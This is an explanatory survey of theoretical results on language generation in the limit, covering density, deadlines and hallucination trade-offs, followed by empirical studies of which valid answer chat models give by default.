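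Naming the target would be much harder, and Mark Gold showed in 1967 that it is impossible in general. Suppose the list contains every arithmetic progression of whole numbers, including those that extend in both directions. The adversary reveals 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner guesses "0 and up". It then reveals −1 and continues upwards until the learner guesses "−1 and up", and so on. The adversary eventually reveals every whole number, so the target is the set of all whole numbers, but the learner has guessed something else infinitely often. Generating is easy with the same list, because every progression that contains 3 and 7 also contains 11, 15 and 19. A generator that has seen 3 and 7 can output those without knowing the target.

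Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that one generator succeeds for every numbered list of languages, but first-fit fails on some lists. Suppose the first language is all positive integers and the second, which is the target, is the even numbers. Every even number is also in the first language, so first-fit never moves past it and keeps outputting odd numbers.

Their generator avoids this by preferring narrow languages. It ignores any language that lacks a revealed string, then keeps each remaining language that is contained in every remaining language before it in the list. These languages form a chain, each inside the one before. Suppose the list starts with all positive integers, the even numbers, the multiples of 3 and the multiples of 4, and the adversary has revealed 4 and 8. The multiples of 3 drop out, and the other three form a chain. The generator outputs 12 from the narrowest, which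 is valid whichever of the three is the target. If the adversary then reveals 6, the multiples of 4 drop out too, and the even numbers become the narrowest language in the chain.

At step t, the generator considers the first t languages and outputs the first unrevealed string in the last language of the chain. To see why this works, suppose the target is number 50 on the list. Any of the 49 earlier languages that doesn't contain the whole target lacks some string in it, and the adversary must eventually reveal that string, which rules the language out. Once all such languages are ruled out and the generator has reached step 50, the target stays in the chain permanently, because every remaining earlier language contains it. The last language in the chain is then either the target or a subset of it. The generator cannot detect when this point has come.

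### Valid for ever with almost no coverage

If every positive integer is valid, a generator that outputs only powers of 10 succeeds in this game, although it misses nearly everything. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's generator can do almost as badly. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Language Generation Made Simple*, give an example in which language number i contains the numbers from 1 to i and everything from 2^i upwards. Language 1 is then the set of all positive integers. Suppose that is the target, and the adversary simply counts upwards:

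| Step | Revealed so far | Last language in the chain | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2, and everything from 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 to 3, and everything from 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 to 4, and everything from 16 | 16 |

At every step, a new narrow language fits the examples, and the generator switches to it. All its outputs are valid, but they are the powers of 2, and only 19 of them are below a million.

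Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare the generator's early invalid outputs to hallucination in language models, and its later narrowing to mode collapse, where a model produces only a small part of what it could. They left open how much breadth a generator must give up to become reliably valid.

### Measuring coverage with a ranking

The set of powers of 2 is infinite, so counting outputs doesn't reveal the problem. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, instead put all strings in one ranking, for example by importance. For each n, they take the first n strings of the target and find the share that the generator produces. A string counts only if the generator outputs it before the adversary reveals it. The lower density is the worst such share as n grows:

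lower density = lim inf (number of the first n target strings that the generator produces) / n.

"Lim inf" means the lowest level to which the share keeps returning as we go down the ranking. Suppose a generator produces only the numbers from 3^k to 2 × 3^k, for every k. Its share rises to about 3/4 at the end of each block and falls to about 1/2 before the next, so its lower density is 1/2. The powers of 2 have a lower density of 0.

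The ranking has to be the same for every language on the list. If the ranking differed between languages, the same outputs could cover one possible target well and another badly, and the generator isn't given the identity of the real one.

No deterministic generator can guarantee producing more than half of the target, even if it knows what the target is. Suppose the target is all positive integers and the adversary always reveals the smallest number that neither player has produced. It reveals 1, the generator outputs 2, the adversary reveals 3, and so on. Skipping ahead doesn't help the generator. Until the first n numbers run out, the adversary takes one of them at every step and the generator takes at most one, so the generator gets at most half. The adversary must eventually reveal the generator's numbers too, but it can do so rarely enough that the shares hardly change. The limit arises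 because the generator outputs only one string per step, and a generator that outputs nine could get 90%.

Kleinberg and Wei's first generator guaranteed a lower density of 1/8. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2025) then raised the guarantee to 1/2 for every numbered list of languages, which is the best possible. It also shows that if the adversary withholds part of the target forever and the strings it reveals have a lower density of α, the generator can still guarantee α/2. Allowing invalid outputs forever at a limited rate wouldn't raise the limit of 1/2, but *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) shows that it makes generation possible for some collections of languages too large to number.

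An example from Kleinberg and Wei's first paper shows how a valid generator can avoid collapse. Language k contains the numbers from 1 to k and all multiples of 100, and another language contains every positive integer. A generator that outputs only multiples of 100 is valid for every language but covers only 1% of the positive integers. A generator can instead respond to each revealed multiple of 100 with another multiple of 100, and to any other revealed number n with the next unused number after n. There is no evidence that this next number is valid, but if the target is language k, at most k of the revealed numbers can prompt such a guess, so the generator makes at most k errors. If the target is all positive integers, it outputs about half of them.

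### A generator that waits before narrowing its guess

Cai and colleagues reach 1/2 with a much simpler method. They keep the chain, with a slightly different definition, and change how far down the list it extends. The current guess is the last language in the chain. The generator considers only the first s languages, starting with s = 1, and keeps a counter c that also starts at 1. Each step then goes as follows:

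1. The adversary reveals a string, and the generator drops the languages that lack it.
2. If this eliminates the current guess, the generator goes back up the chain to the last language that still fits. It reduces s to that language's number and adds 1 to c.
3. If the guess has survived and has not changed for 2^c steps, the generator increases s by 1. If the wider view changes the guess, it adds 1 to c.
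4. The generator outputs the highest-ranked string in its guess that neither player has produced.

In the example with the powers of 2, this generator soon settles on the set of all positive integers, because by the time it considers one of the narrow languages, the adversary has already revealed a number that the language lacks. If the adversary counts upwards, the generator then stays just ahead of it and produces nearly every number first. The generator has to wait longer after each change of guess. Cai and colleagues point out that extending the view more slowly on a fixed schedule is not enough, since similar examples defeat any such schedule, even one where s grows only as fast as the logarithm of t.

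To show that this guarantees half, we can compare the strings that the adversary produces first with the generator's outputs. The generator always outputs the highest-ranked unused string in its current guess. If the adversary first produces a string in that guess, the generator's previous output therefore ranks above it. Each such string is matched with a different, higher-ranked string that the generator produced.

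The remaining losses are strings outside the current guess, which eliminate it. Suppose one of them sends the generator back from a narrow language B to a wider language A. Before it moved from A towards B, the generator must have kept A as its guess for at least 2^c steps. The lost string was in A and unused all that time, so every output from those steps ranks above it. Since c rises with every change of guess, we can assign each such loss its own separate group of outputs, and the groups contain at least 2, 4, 8 and so on. If there are w of these losses among the first n strings, then

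2 + 4 + … + 2^w ≤ n,

so w is at most log₂ n. That is fewer than 20 in the first million strings. The adversary can trick the generator into narrowing its guess again and again, but it has to give up about twice as many strings each time.

Together, the players produce all of the first n strings. The generator therefore gets at least

(n − log₂ n − M)/2,

where M counts the strings it lost before its guesses settled inside the target. As n grows, this share approaches 1/2. But M can be any finite number, depending on the target and the adversary, so there is no guarantee for the first million strings or for any other fixed number. Lower density also ignores how long a string takes to appear, whereas the deadlines of Ganju and colleagues make some invalid outputs unavoidable.

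The proof has been checked in Lean, in a library described in *GenLimitLib* (Li and Zhang, 2026). The library covers 30 papers on this game and related ones. Building it exposed a gap in the published proof of another theorem, and Li and Zhang repaired that gap.

### Random choices against a fixed order

The adversary in the race for strings reacts to each output. If it must instead fix its whole order in advance, as when someone collects the examples before the generator runs, a generator that makes random choices can do better. Cai and colleagues prove that such a generator can produce 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the target on average, and that no generator can guarantee more.

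In the simplest case, the generator knows the target and divides its strings into blocks. Whenever the adversary reveals a string from a block, the generator outputs a random unused string from the same block. An adversary that can't react to the generator's output will sometimes waste a turn by revealing a string the generator has already produced. With blocks of four, the generator produces an average of 2.17 strings per block, or 54%.

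In a very large block, suppose the adversary has revealed a fraction x of the strings. Let v be the fraction of the unrevealed strings that the generator hasn't produced either. The adversary's turns leave v the same on average, because whether a string is next in a fixed order has nothing to do with whether the generator has taken it. Each of the generator's turns removes one string from the unrevealed part, which makes up 1 − x of the block. So v falls at the rate 1/(1 − x), which gives

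v = 1 + ln(1 − x).

This reaches zero at x = 1 − 1/e. Up to that point, the generator has produced one new string for each string revealed, so it has produced about 63% of the block. For an unknown target, Cai and colleagues create the blocks as the game proceeds and use the same waiting rule before narrowing the guess. The guarantee holds on average over the generator's random choices. Against an adversary that can see those choices as they happen, the limit is still 1/2.

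### Several rankings at once

One user might rank programs by length and another by speed. Cai and colleagues prove that a generator can guarantee a lower density of 1/2 in any finite number of rankings at once, so it doesn't have to compromise between them. If the generator chooses randomly and the order of examples is fixed, it can guarantee 1 − 1/e in all of them.

For a known, finite set of strings, the method is to group them into pairs that are close together in every ranking. When the adversary reveals one string, the generator outputs its partner, so it gets exactly one string from each pair. The top n strings in any ranking then consist mostly of complete pairs, and the generator has half of those. Some pairs have one member inside the top n and one outside. With m strings and k rankings, a suitable pairing keeps the number of split pairs to at most

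4 × (m/2)^(1 − 1/k).

For a million strings and two rankings, the formula allows 2,828 split pairs out of 500,000, so the generator is certain to have at least 48.5% of the top 100,000 strings in each ranking. With ten rankings, the formula allows more split pairs than there are pairs, so it guarantees nothing until the set is much larger. Adding rankings doesn't lower the share eventually guaranteed as the set grows, but it can greatly increase the set size needed for any guarantee.

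A generator can therefore serve users with different priorities without any input identifying the user, as long as it has all their rankings in advance. However, it might miss a user's top ten strings entirely and still cover half of their ranking in the long run.

### Missing regions

A generator can also have a high lower density and still miss every string in a long stretch of the ranking. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026) considers a generator that produces every positive integer except those from 2^k to 2^k + k, for each k. It misses only 210 of the first million numbers, and its lower density is 1. But it misses all 20 numbers from 524,288 to 524,307, and the gaps keep getting longer without limit. If neighbouring numbers stood for related texts, such as poems in one style, the generator would leave out whole styles. Using more rankings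 doesn't solve this, because a finite number of them can all place the same region far down.

Kleinberg and Wei therefore use a stricter measure, lower Banach density. For each length, they find the smallest share of strings that the generator produces in any stretch of the target, wherever it starts, rather than in the first n strings alone. The lower Banach density is the limit of that share as the stretches get longer. The generator with the gaps has a lower Banach density of 0.

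By this measure, the universal guarantee of 1/2 fails. For some lists of languages, every generator that eventually becomes valid must leave arbitrarily long stretches of some target almost empty. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, explain why using a chain of languages inside the target. The adversary starts by revealing strings only from the narrowest language. A generator that is eventually valid must at some point confine itself to that language, since it could be the target. The adversary then reveals a string from the next layer, meaning the strings that the next language in the chain adds. The generator can now use that layer, but it has already lost the first string in it. From a layer with m strings in a given stretch, it can be sure of only m/2, rounded down. For a stretch of 12 strings, the division into layers makes a large difference:

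| Layers in the stretch | Strings the generator can secure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One layer of 12 | 6 | 1/2 |
| Three layers of 4 | 6 | 1/2 |
| Four layers of 3 | 4 | 1/3 |
| Twelve layers of 1 | 0 | 0 |

In a layer with an odd number of strings, the generator produces half a string fewer than an even split would give. Ten such layers reduce its output by five strings, which hardly matters in a stretch of a million. The loss is serious only if the number of layers can grow with the length of the stretch. It doesn't affect ordinary lower density, because outputs elsewhere in the ranking make up for it.

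Kleinberg and Wei had already found a condition that prevents this. Their test removes languages from the list in rounds. The first round removes every language that has some finite set of strings that no narrower language on the list contains, and each later round does the same with the languages that remain. If a finite number of rounds empties the list, a generator can guarantee 1/2 in every long stretch. The example with the multiples of 100 meets this condition in two rounds. The first round removes every language except the set of all positive integers, because showing the number k rules out the languages that stop before k. (If k is a multiple of 100, language k is the same as the one before it.) The second round removes that set.

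The later paper gives a formula for the best local guarantee for any target. This guarantee can be any number from 0 to 1/2, depending on the list, and a single generator achieves it for every target.

This no longer holds when strings have two or more coordinates, as they do in the numerical representations that language models use for text. A region is then a box, defined by a range for each coordinate. Long, thin boxes can reduce the local density to 0 even when the generator knows the target, so Kleinberg and Wei also study a version that ignores boxes with very few target strings for their size.

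Even without those boxes, a generator may have to favour some targets over others. In one family of languages, one generator can guarantee 1/4 for a special target, and a different generator can guarantee 1/2 for each of the others. But if a single generator guarantees x for the special target and y for each of the others, x + y is at most 1/2. A generator that guarantees 1/4 for the special target can therefore guarantee at most 1/4 for the others, and one that guarantees 1/2 for the others can guarantee nothing for the special target. Roughly, the special target and the others need coverage in boxes that run in different directions, and the generator has to choose its outputs before the examples reveal which target it faces. A designer would have to decide in advance which targets matter most.

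## Producing higher-ranked strings before a deadline

Under lower density, a top-ranked program generated after a billion steps counts as much as one generated at step 3. Ganju and colleagues therefore add a deadline for each rank. They interpret the ranking as an inductive bias, but their examples, from short programs to plausible dialogue, only motivate the model. The paper contains no experiments, and its guarantees hold for any fixed ordering of the strings, including one that ranks obscure proofs above clear ones.

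### Deadlines and timely density

A deadline function D gives the step D(i) by which the generator must produce the ith string of the target language. Suppose D(i) = i², and the five highest-ranked strings fare as follows:

| Rank | Deadline | What happens | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | The adversary reveals it at step 1 | No |
| 2 | 4 | The generator produces it at step 3 | Yes |
| 3 | 9 | The generator produces it at step 12 | No |
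| 4 | 16 | The generator produces it at step 7 | Yes |
| 5 | 25 | The generator produces it at step 20 | Yes |

The timely density at rank 5 is 3/5. Without deadlines it would be 4/5, because the third string would count too. A generator's overall score is the long-run worst case of its timely density, as with ordinary lower density.

Ganju and colleagues call any output outside the target language a hallucination. The hallucination rate at step t is the expected share of the first t outputs that are hallucinations. What a generator can guarantee depends on this rate and on how fast the deadlines grow:

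| Hallucinations | Deadlines | Best guaranteed timely density |
|---|---|---|
| Eventually stop | None | 1/2 |
| Eventually stop | Any | 0 |
| Continue, at a rate that falls to zero | Proportional to rank, such as 100i | 0 |
| Continue, at a rate that falls to zero | Faster growing, such as i² | 1/2 |

The first row is Kleinberg and Wei's earlier result, and the other three are new. The second row is the most surprising, because it holds even for extremely long deadlines.

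### Why a cautious generator misses its deadlines

The impossibility proofs use a chain of languages. In one of the paper's examples, language j contains every number from 1 to 2^(j+1) − 1 and, after that, only powers of 2. Language 3 is 1 to 15, followed by 16, 32, 64 and so on. Each language in the chain lies inside the next, and together they make up all the positive integers, a set that is also on the list of languages. Each language in the chain contains a shrinking share of the numbers further down the ranking. Language 3, for example, contains only 31 of the first million.

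Suppose the target is the set of all positive integers, but so far the adversary has revealed only members of language 3. The generator can't rule out that language 3 is the target. If it is guaranteed to stop hallucinating eventually, it can produce only finitely many numbers outside language 3 while the adversary continues this way. Suppose it produces 100. With D(i) = i², the adversary can continue until step 10^12, when the millionth string is due. By then the generator has produced at most 131 of the first million numbers, 31 in language 3 and 100 outside it, so its timely density at that rank is at most 0.0131%.

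The adversary then moves to language 4 and waits again, for longer if necessary. Each wait is finite, so the adversary eventually reveals every positive integer, as the rules require. The generator may produce many of the missing numbers after each move, but their deadlines have already passed. Later deadlines don't help, because the adversary can always wait until enough of them have passed.

A generator whose hallucination rate only has to fall to zero can make an unlimited number of guesses outside language 3. But with deadlines of 100i, 10,000 strings are due by step one million, and the number due grows in proportion to the number of steps. To produce half of these strings on time, the generator would have to guess outside language 3 on about 0.5% of all steps for as long as the adversary stays in language 3. If language 3 were the target, the generator's hallucination rate would then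 never fall below about 0.5%.

The same comparison works for any deadline function. Divide the number of strings due by step t by t itself. If the hallucination rate falls faster than this ratio, the adversary can force a timely density of zero. For D(i) = i², about √t strings are due by step t, so the barrier is of order 1/√t:

| Deadline for rank i | Strings due by step 1,000,000 | Order of the barrier |
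|---|---|---|
| i^1.5 | 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| i² | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| i³ | 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2^i | about 20 | 1 in 50,000 |

These figures show how the barrier scales. The theorem describes the error rate only in the long run, so the figures are not minimum error rates at the millionth step.

A timely density of zero means that the generator's share keeps falling back close to zero, though it can rise in between. Ganju and colleagues prove that a generator that eventually stops hallucinating can have an upper density of 1/2, meaning that its share repeatedly returns close to 1/2, even with the very tight deadline D(i) = i.

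That generator builds on a procedure by Kleinberg and Wei that guesses a language at every step. From some point on, all the procedure's guesses lie inside the target, and it guesses the target itself infinitely often. Whenever a guess strictly contains the previous one, the new generator adds it to a queue. It works through the queue one language at a time, always producing the language's highest-ranked string that is unused and not yet late. It moves on once the share of the language it has produced on time passes a threshold, and these thresholds rise towards 1/2. Suppose it starts on the target at step 1,000. The first 1,000 strings are already late, and the adversary may have taken another 1,000, but the generator gets about half of the rest. It therefore produces about 49,000 of the first 100,000 strings on time, or 49%.

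### Mixing safe outputs with guesses

To reach 1/2 reliably, Ganju and colleagues combine a safe generator, which eventually stops hallucinating, with occasional guesses. Kleinberg and Wei's generator supplies the safe outputs. With D(i) = i², the algorithm works as follows:

1. Divide the steps into epochs that end at the deadlines, so epoch m has 2m − 1 steps.
2. At each step of epoch m, make a guess with probability 10·C(m)/(2m − 1), or with certainty if that number exceeds 1. Here C(m) is a whole number that grows slowly with m.
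3. For a guess, pick one of the first C(m) languages on the list at random and output its highest-ranked unused string.
4. At all other steps, output what the safe generator would have produced.

Suppose C(m) is √m, rounded down. In epoch 10,000, the algorithm chooses among 100 languages and makes about 1,000 guesses in 19,999 steps. If the target is one of those languages, about ten guesses come from it, and the other 990 may all be hallucinations. As m grows, guesses become a smaller and smaller share of the outputs, so the hallucination rate falls to zero.

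Each guess from the target produces the highest-ranked target string that neither player has used. Only one more string falls due in each epoch, so ten such guesses per epoch are more than enough. Once the target has been on the candidate list long enough, the two players together have therefore produced all of the first i strings by the ith deadline.

The generator must still produce half of the first i strings. If the safe generator and the adversary would have covered these strings before the deadline without any guesses, the safe generator has about half of them, and the guesses have displaced only a few of its outputs. Otherwise, the adversary has not yet had time to take more than about half, and the generator has already secured the strings that the adversary left.

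Each of the first i strings also has its own, earlier deadline, so the algorithm is run with stricter deadlines than necessary. Suppose it aims to deal with the first i strings by step i^1.5 instead of i². For i = 10,000, that is step one million. Only the first 1,000 strings had deadlines before then, so at most 10% can have missed their own deadlines. For i = 100 million, the figure is 1%, and it approaches zero as i grows. Stricter deadlines require more guesses, so the proof uses only slightly stricter ones when the permitted hallucination rate is close to the barrier.

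The method achieves a timely density of 1/2 with any hallucination rate that falls to zero more slowly than the barrier. For deadlines of i², the rate could fall as t^(−0.4), which is about 4 in 1,000 at a million steps. Because the method uses the safe generator as a black box, it also extends to imperfect examples. If the adversary withholds part of the target forever, the guarantee is the same as without deadlines.

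### The golden-ratio conjecture

This method is slow when the target is far down the list of languages. The generator can't guess from language number s until C(m) reaches s. With C(m) = √m, language 100 becomes a candidate only in epoch 10,000, just before step 100 million. A faster-growing C would help, but C must grow more slowly than the epoch length, or the guesses would not become rare.

If the deadline is i^(1+α), the length of epoch m grows as m^α, so the wait for language s is roughly s^(1/α) epochs. A small α tightens the deadlines for strings but delays languages further down the list, and a large α does the reverse. Ganju and colleagues balance the two by setting the exponents 1 + α and 1/α equal. This gives α² + α = 1, so α is about 0.618 and both exponents are about 1.618, the golden ratio. They conjecture that this number determines the best possible trade-off between timely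 strings and timely languages.

The argument for the conjecture is weak. It describes one algorithm and doesn't show that others must face the same trade-off. It is also unclear why the exponents should be equal, since a designer might care much more about one kind of delay than the other. The units don't seem to match either. The paper describes s^(1/α) as a time, but in the algorithm it counts epochs, while i^(1+α) counts steps. Epoch s^(1/α) ends at about step s^(1+1/α), so equating the exponents in steps gives 1 + 1/α = 1 + α. Then α = 1 and both exponents are 2.

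The conjecture still appears to be open as of early December 2026. The closest result, in Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold's *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (2026), concerns a different trade-off, between making few mistakes in total and stopping them early. A generator can keep its total number of mistakes on the ith language to the order of log₂ i. On some lists, however, a generator that stops making mistakes as early as possible, up to a constant factor, must make at least i − 2 mistakes on the ith language. For language 1,000, that is at least 998 mistakes instead of a small multiple of ten. A target's place on the list can therefore matter a great deal, but the paper's model has no deadlines for individual strings.

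### Hallucination without deadlines

In other work from 2026, Panigrahi and colleagues study continuing hallucination without deadlines. They build one of their unnumbered collections, for which hallucination is unavoidable, from an infinite tree in which every node has two branches. A node at depth d holds d strings, and each language consists of all the strings along one endless path from the root.

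When the adversary reveals a string, all the other strings at its node must be valid, so the generator can safely output one of them. It has to guess only when the adversary reveals the last string at a node. Finishing the first m nodes takes 1 + 2 + … + m steps, so the generator guesses at most 1,413 times in a million steps. The hallucination rate therefore falls to zero. But the adversary can keep causing hallucinations forever, because after finishing a node it can always continue along a branch that makes the generator's last guess wrong.

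Panigrahi and colleagues show that every rate above 0 and up to 1 is the lowest possible for some collection. They do this by adding strings that a generator can't infer from others at the same node. The extreme case is the collection of all infinite sets of positive integers, where the generator never produces a valid string if the adversary always reveals a number larger than any that either player has used.

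The hierarchy extends to coverage. For instance, there is a collection on which a generator can reach a density of 20% with a hallucination rate of 10%. No generator can hallucinate less on that collection, even by covering less, or reach a higher density, even by hallucinating more. Panigrahi and colleagues leave open whether accepting more hallucinations ever allows more coverage in their setting, where the adversary reveals the whole target and there are no deadlines.

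Risking invalid outputs can help when the adversary withholds strings. *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell, 2026) studies a generator that usually makes safe choices but occasionally outputs the next unused string from a list of all possible strings, valid or not. Suppose the adversary reveals an evenly spread 10% of the target and withholds the rest for ever. The best coverage guarantee for a generator that eventually stops hallucinating is 5% of the target. The exploring generator eventually produces every withheld string, so it covers at least 90%.

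The exploratory outputs can be extremely rare. If they occur only at steps 2, 4, 8 and so on, there are 19 in the first million steps, and the hundredth doesn't come until step 2^100. Strauss and colleagues set no deadlines, so this delay doesn't affect their guarantee. Ganju and colleagues' barrier can be read as a minimum for how often a generator has to explore if it must also produce strings on time.

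A guarantee that the hallucination rate falls to zero also doesn't ensure a low rate by any fixed deadline. *No-Regret Language Generation* (Li, Raman and Tewari, 2026) considers the languages that contain every string except for some finite set. A suitable generator eventually stops making mistakes for every target. But for any number of steps T, there is a target for which its first T outputs are all invalid, because the excluded set can consist of exactly those outputs. Ganju and colleagues' guarantee has the same limitation, because it holds only from some step onwards, and that step can depend on the target and on the order of the examples.

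Li, Raman and Tewari instead ask for one bound on mistakes that covers every target and every order. Such a bound exists for a collection if a learner that sees the right answer after each prediction can predict which strings are valid with at most d mistakes in total. A generator for the same collection, which never finds out whether its outputs are valid, can then keep its mistakes in T steps to the order of d·log(1 + T/d), which grows slowly with T.

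### Whether hallucination is necessary

Ganju and colleagues conclude that hallucination is "a necessary ingredient for achieving breadth" when the outputs must also reflect an inductive bias. This is true in their game, but it may not be true of language models, because it depends on several features of the game that real systems need not share.

The adversary uses the worst possible order, revealing strings from each small language until the generator has missed nearly all its recent deadlines, and only then revealing a string outside it. If the examples instead arrived in order of rank, the generator would miss few deadlines on the chain of languages above. Suppose the target is again the set of all positive integers. Once the generator sees 17, every number up to 31 must be valid, because each language in the chain that contains 17 contains all of them. It can then produce 18 just before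 the adversary reveals it, then 19, and so on. When it sees 32, it can't yet tell whether 33 is valid, but it can safely output a larger power of 2. It misses at most one number between each power of 2 and the next, never hallucinates, and has a timely density of 1 even with D(i) = i. Training data rarely arrive in order of rank, but nobody orders them to make a particular model miss its deadlines either.

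The generator also has no checker. If it could privately test whether any string belongs to the target, it could go down the ranking at each step and output the first unused string that passes. It would never hallucinate, and since the adversary can take only one string per step, it would get about half of the target. Its outputs would also always be on time, even with D(i) = i, because its tth output must be at position t or later in the ranking. The barrier therefore comes from having to test guesses by outputting them. When a developer can run a test suite before showing a program to anyone, the generator's bad guesses use computing time, but the user need not see them.

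But most checkers test for less than we want. *Flood and Harvest* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) models a generator of mathematics with a perfect proof checker. The target is valuable theorems, which are only some of the theorems the checker accepts. The paper's example of a theorem that is accepted but not valuable is a machine-verified identity that involves the gamma and zeta functions and the golden ratio but amounts to 1 + 1 = 2.

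With the checker, the generator never has to output anything false, but it still has to guess which truths are valuable, so it may have to output trivial ones. For one family of languages, if the published literature contains 10% of the valuable theorems, a generator that outputs only finitely many trivial statements can cover at most 5% of the valuable theorems. A generator that may output trivial statements forever, even at a rate that falls to zero, can cover 95%.

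Ganju and colleagues' game also requires the generator to output a string at every step. Letting it output nothing would prevent hallucinations but wouldn't improve coverage, because it would miss the same deadlines as a cautious generator. Letting it label its guesses would be more useful. In the algorithm that mixes safe outputs with guesses, the safe outputs are all valid from some point on, so every later hallucination would be labeled a guess. The generator would still produce the same strings by the same deadlines, but after that point it would never present an invalid string as certain. The theorem therefore shows that the generator must guess, but not that it must mislead anyone.

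*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes hallucination in real models to training and evaluation that reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Ganju and colleagues' scoring creates a similar incentive, because correct guesses earn credit and wrong ones are not penalised as long as they become rare. Labelling only the doubtful outputs is easier than proving that the others are valid. *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation* (2026) defines a certificate as requiring an output to be valid for every language that fits the evidence so far. For some collections of languages, a generator can eventually produce only valid outputs but can never certify them, even if it can ask whether particular strings belong to the target language.

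In this model, "earlier" means after fewer examples, not higher in a list of answers to one request. The generator produces one string per step and can never repeat it. With deadlines of i², only 1,000 strings are due in the first million steps, so most of the million outputs can have any rank. A generator could meet all these deadlines and still produce its most preferred program only once, between two obscure ones. A chat model that answers the same question a million times can repeat itself, and each user may see only one answer.

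## Which valid answer language models give first

A chat model usually returns one answer, even when many would be acceptable. Its default answer is the valid answer it gives most often. Asking the same question repeatedly reveals the default, but it is harder to find out why that answer comes first and whether the model could still give the others. Nobody can list every valid answer to a request such as "write a poem about autumn", so Hou and Tang used puzzles whose solutions they could list completely.

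### Puzzles with known solutions

In the symbolic puzzles, five entities called E1 to E5 each take a different value from V1 to V5. Facts such as "E1 is not in V2" leave two, four or six complete assignments possible. For a second set, the researchers took 48 logic puzzles about people in houses and removed clues until two to four solutions remained. In one puzzle, the clues put Arnold, a tennis fan, in house 1, Eric in house 2 and Peter in house 3. Either Eric or Peter could be the soccer fan, and the other prefers basketball. The researchers told the models in the prompts that any solution satisfying the clues was acceptable.

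Hou and Tang sent each puzzle 32 times to each of six open-weight models with 1.7 to 117 billion parameters. If a model picked at random among six solutions, with equal chances for each, its most frequent solution would make up about 26% of the answers. This is more than a sixth because random picks rarely split evenly. The actual share was 28 to 47 percentage points higher. With two solutions, random picking would give about 57%, and the actual share was 21 to 42 points higher.

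The models also tended to have the same default. Across the 15 pairs of models, the defaults matched on 63% to 91% of the symbolic puzzles and 66% to 95% of the house puzzles. If one model in each pair had chosen at random, the defaults would have matched on about 30% of the symbolic puzzles and about 39% of the house puzzles.

A model might omit the other solutions because it can't find them or because it ranks them lower. To separate these explanations, the researchers added facts that left only one solution. On the six-solution puzzles, some solutions made up only 4% to 10% of the three main models' answers on average when no facts were added. When the added facts singled out those solutions, the models gave them at least 95% of the time. Two other models gave the correct solution for all 2,304 of their requests of this kind.

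Extra facts also make a puzzle easier, so this test alone could overstate which solutions the models can find. But four of the models found other solutions when the researchers just asked for a different one, without adding facts. The first two answers together covered 56% to 75% of all the solutions.

### A search order that predicts the default

Suppose A, B and C each need a different room from 1, 2 and 3, and B can't have room 3. Two searches that try the rooms in order and stop at the first complete solution can find different solutions if they take the people in different orders. A search that takes people in name order gives room 1 to A, room 2 to B and room 3 to C. A search that starts with the person who has the fewest options gives room 1 to B, then room 2 to A and room 3 to C.

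In early data, the models' answers resembled those of the fewest-options search. Hou and Tang then tested this on 48 new symbolic puzzles, each written in four ways, and recorded the predicted answers before running the models. The fewest-options and name-order searches gave different answers on about 150 of the 192 versions. On these, the three main models gave the fewest-options answer in 42% to 48% of requests and the name-order answer in 11% to 16%. The gap was between 26 and 45 percentage points in all six models, including two that the researchers added after developing the explanation. Over all 192 versions, the fewest-options search predicted the most frequent valid answer 63% to 69% of the time, compared with about 21% for a random guess.

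If models behave as though they try values in the order the prompt lists them, reversing the list should change their default answer. To test this, the researchers replaced V1 to V5 with arbitrary words, so that the labels had no familiar order. When they reversed both the list of values and the order of exclusions within the facts, the share of the newly predicted answer rose by 42 to 49 points in the main models. Reversing the list had an effect of about 40 points, and reversing the exclusions had an effect of 4 to 7. We would expect this from a search that tries values in their listed order but must check every fact wherever it appears.

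Reversing the lists in the house puzzles had a similar effect in all six models, of 30 to 52 points. In the example above, a search that goes house by house through the list "basketball, tennis, soccer" makes Eric the basketball fan, or the soccer fan if the list is reversed.

The search explanation leaves many answers unexplained. Hou and Tang fitted the symbolic answers with a mixture of eight search procedures and a random choice. The procedures received 52% to 80% of the weight, depending on the model, and the remaining answers looked random. It is also unclear which search fits best. An entity with few options usually appears in many facts, and when the researchers separated these two properties with an either-or fact, only two models clearly followed the number of options. In the house puzzles, three searches reached the same solution 41 times out of 48, so the default answers can't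 distinguish them.

The fewest-options rule also doesn't hold for every task. For calendar scheduling, the researchers predicted that models would choose the earliest possible time. Five of the six did, but the smallest model chose it less often than chance. Shuffling the participants, days and busy periods in the prompt did not make the answers more varied, presumably because the order of the hours doesn't depend on the prompt. In trip planning, the fewest-options rule did not predict the default answer of any of the three models that could do the task.

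### Typicality bias

A prompt that asks for a joke about coffee has no list of values to search. In such cases, a language model's own probabilities provide an ordering. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that preference training exaggerates this ordering because human raters favour familiar text, a tendency they call typicality bias. They write the reward for a reply y as

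r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln π_ref(y).

Here r_true is how good the reply really is, π_ref(y) is its probability under the model before preference training, and α is the strength of the bias. As in the derivation of implicit reward models, ideal training with penalty β makes each reply's probability proportional to π_ref(y)·e^(r(y)/β). The bias term contributes e^((α/β) ln π_ref(y)), which is π_ref(y)^(α/β). The result is

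π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ · e^(r_true(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β.

If several replies are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, so only the power γ changes their relative probabilities. Suppose three equally good jokes start with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and γ is 4. After training, their probabilities are 87%, 11% and 2%. The order hasn't changed, but most users now see only the first joke.

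Zhang and colleagues measured the bias on 6,874 pairs of replies from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated correctness and helpfulness separately. The replies in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to find the more probable reply more helpful, with α estimated at 0.57 or 0.65 depending on which base model was used to compute the probabilities.

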